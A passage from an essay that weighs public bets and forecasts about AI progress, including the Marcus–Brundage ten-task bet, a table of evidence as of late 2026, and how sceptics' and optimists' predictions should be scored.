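- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at nearly human speed
- a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles of driving itself

By early 2025, the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put their chance of winning at 8%. Models had passed 90% on MATH, and xAI had trained Grok 3 on a cluster of at least 100,000 graphics chips, worth well over $1 billion. The bet's terms allowed one of these events but not both. The Olympiad result came later and may not strictly meet the challenge Matthew and Tamay named, which called for formal proofs.

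Someone who worked with robots replied to the offer at the time, predicting that none of the events would happen by 2026 and only the expensive training run would happen by 2030. He was far too pessimistic about mathematics but much closer on household robots. Besiroglu, who later worked on the correction to the Chinchilla formula, has since bet on the other side. In 2025 he bet that within five years AI would write number theory papers good enough for a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each.

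### Marcus's wall

In March 2022 Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which began with Hinton's remark about radiologists. He argued that scaling might already be reaching diminishing returns and did not produce reliable understanding. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 a month later and GPT-4 a year later, and optimists have mocked the title since.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected in May 2026 that his essay was about pure scaling, and GPT-4.5, which came after the essay, gave him some support on that point. But GPT-4 came from much more training as well as better methods, so he was too early in saying that even scaling had reached its limit. The essay can't be scored as a forecast because it gave no date and no measure of progress.

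### The Marcus–Brundage bet in late 2026

Marcus has since been much more specific. Marcus and Brundage agreed on odds of ten to one. If AI manages eight of the ten tasks in time, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. In an ordinary bet, Brundage would need to be more than

20,000 / 22,000 ≈ 91%

sure of winning to accept these terms. But both men promised to donate their amounts whoever wins, so what they are really betting on is who picks the charities. Brundage's actual confidence may have been lower, and a note warns readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds either.

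Taylor judged that Marcus was right to predict that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. A year later the evidence looks like this:

| Task | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes, and summarise it without spoilers | Not established; Marcus still used it as a challenge in May |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Perhaps already met in 2025, according to Taylor |
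| Write engaging biographies and obituaries, at *New York Times* standard, without inventions | No known trial at that standard |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Strong on small puzzle games, mixed on larger ones |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Not established; models still failed most professional tasks in January |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code reliably | Large programs are possible, but reliability is not established |
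| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no help | No sign of success |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no help | No sign of success |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no help | Major results in mathematics, but their independence and importance to science are open to dispute |
| Turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Probably close, after this year's large formalisation projects |

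A later clarification makes the last task easier by limiting it to proofs that depend on existing formal libraries, or on results that a system can trace back to them with a little more reading. To succeed, a system would have to formalise 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Nobody appears to have run that exact test, but models have already formalised much longer proofs.

Planned Obsolescence reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after months of play, and that a newer Claude model, Fable, finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. Both video games are old, and people have written about them at length. In *Slay the Spire 2*, a newer card game, agents won 6 of 10 attempts at the lowest difficulty but none of 21 at a higher one, even with software designed for the game.

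Whether the discovery task counts as done depends heavily on how the judges interpret it. In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Daniel Litt called it the "unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far", according to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, but people still had to rewrite the proof to make it clear. The autumn's results were much more important, but Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. A judge could also say that proving an old conjecture doesn't shift a paradigm.

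Brundage still wins if AI fails two of the tasks. If those are the Pulitzer and the Oscar, AI must do all the others, including writing reliable code and making independent discoveries of the highest quality. It helps him that there is another year to go and that the judges may count a task that is technically feasible even if nobody has built a system for it. But the evidence so far doesn't justify anything like 91% confidence.

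### What past mistakes can show

People remember the most embarrassing predictions, so the well-known ones are not a fair sample. An optimist can cite Bar-Hillel and Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall, and a pessimist can cite Simon, Newell and Musk. Taylor notes that her collection is also skewed, because people who publish bold forecasts about the next year usually expect AI to be impressive. The forecasts she graded mostly overestimated progress in 2025, while Todd's panel mostly underestimated it.

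Fixed lists avoid some of this. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded all 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. This 48% success rate is hard to interpret without stated odds, because it would be excellent for long shots but poor for near certainties.

Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI from July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Within a year, forecasters were badly underestimating progress on the MATH benchmark. Forecasts can therefore err in either direction, and raising all of them because of recent underestimates may overcorrect.

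"Never" also needs different treatment from "not by 2025". One counterexample refutes "never", but no date can confirm it, as readers of Armstrong and colleagues pointed out. One of them called Dreyfus a stopped clock and suggested comparing sceptics with a program that always predicts no change. To make such a comparison fair, one has to break "never" into yearly forecasts. Suppose an invention arrives in the 20th year. Someone who says "certainly not this year" every year is right 19 times and has an average Brier score of

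1 / 20 = 0.05

while someone who says 50% every year scores 0.25. The stubborn forecaster looks far more accurate but gives no warning of the only event that matters. For this reason a good average score can't show that a sceptic understands the technology, and it is better to ask whether the reasons were right, as Armstrong and colleagues did with Dreyfus.

Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show whose long-term forecasts are right. In FRI's tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views about risks over the rest of the century. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave it 9%. The benchmark results are only a weak reason to trust the experts' estimate more, because models could keep beating forecasts on tests without becoming generally intelligent.

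*Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* argues that researchers have refuted so many sceptics that they now dismiss new objections without considering them. This is a real danger, because new objections may concern a different kind of problem. The article's claim that deep learning was "really bad at" predicting the future has held up only partly. In a later comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, better than the general public and not far behind superforecasters. However, the article was mainly about predicting crime or job performance for individuals, where simple statistical methods are hard to beat, and forecasting world events doesn't test that.

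Earlier failed predictions count against a new one when it relies on the same reason. A critic who says today that networks can't combine familiar things in new ways has to explain why that reason has failed so often. But nobody has properly tested whether networks will learn a job over six months, and Bar-Hillel's error about translation doesn't make a critic who doubts it less likely to be right.
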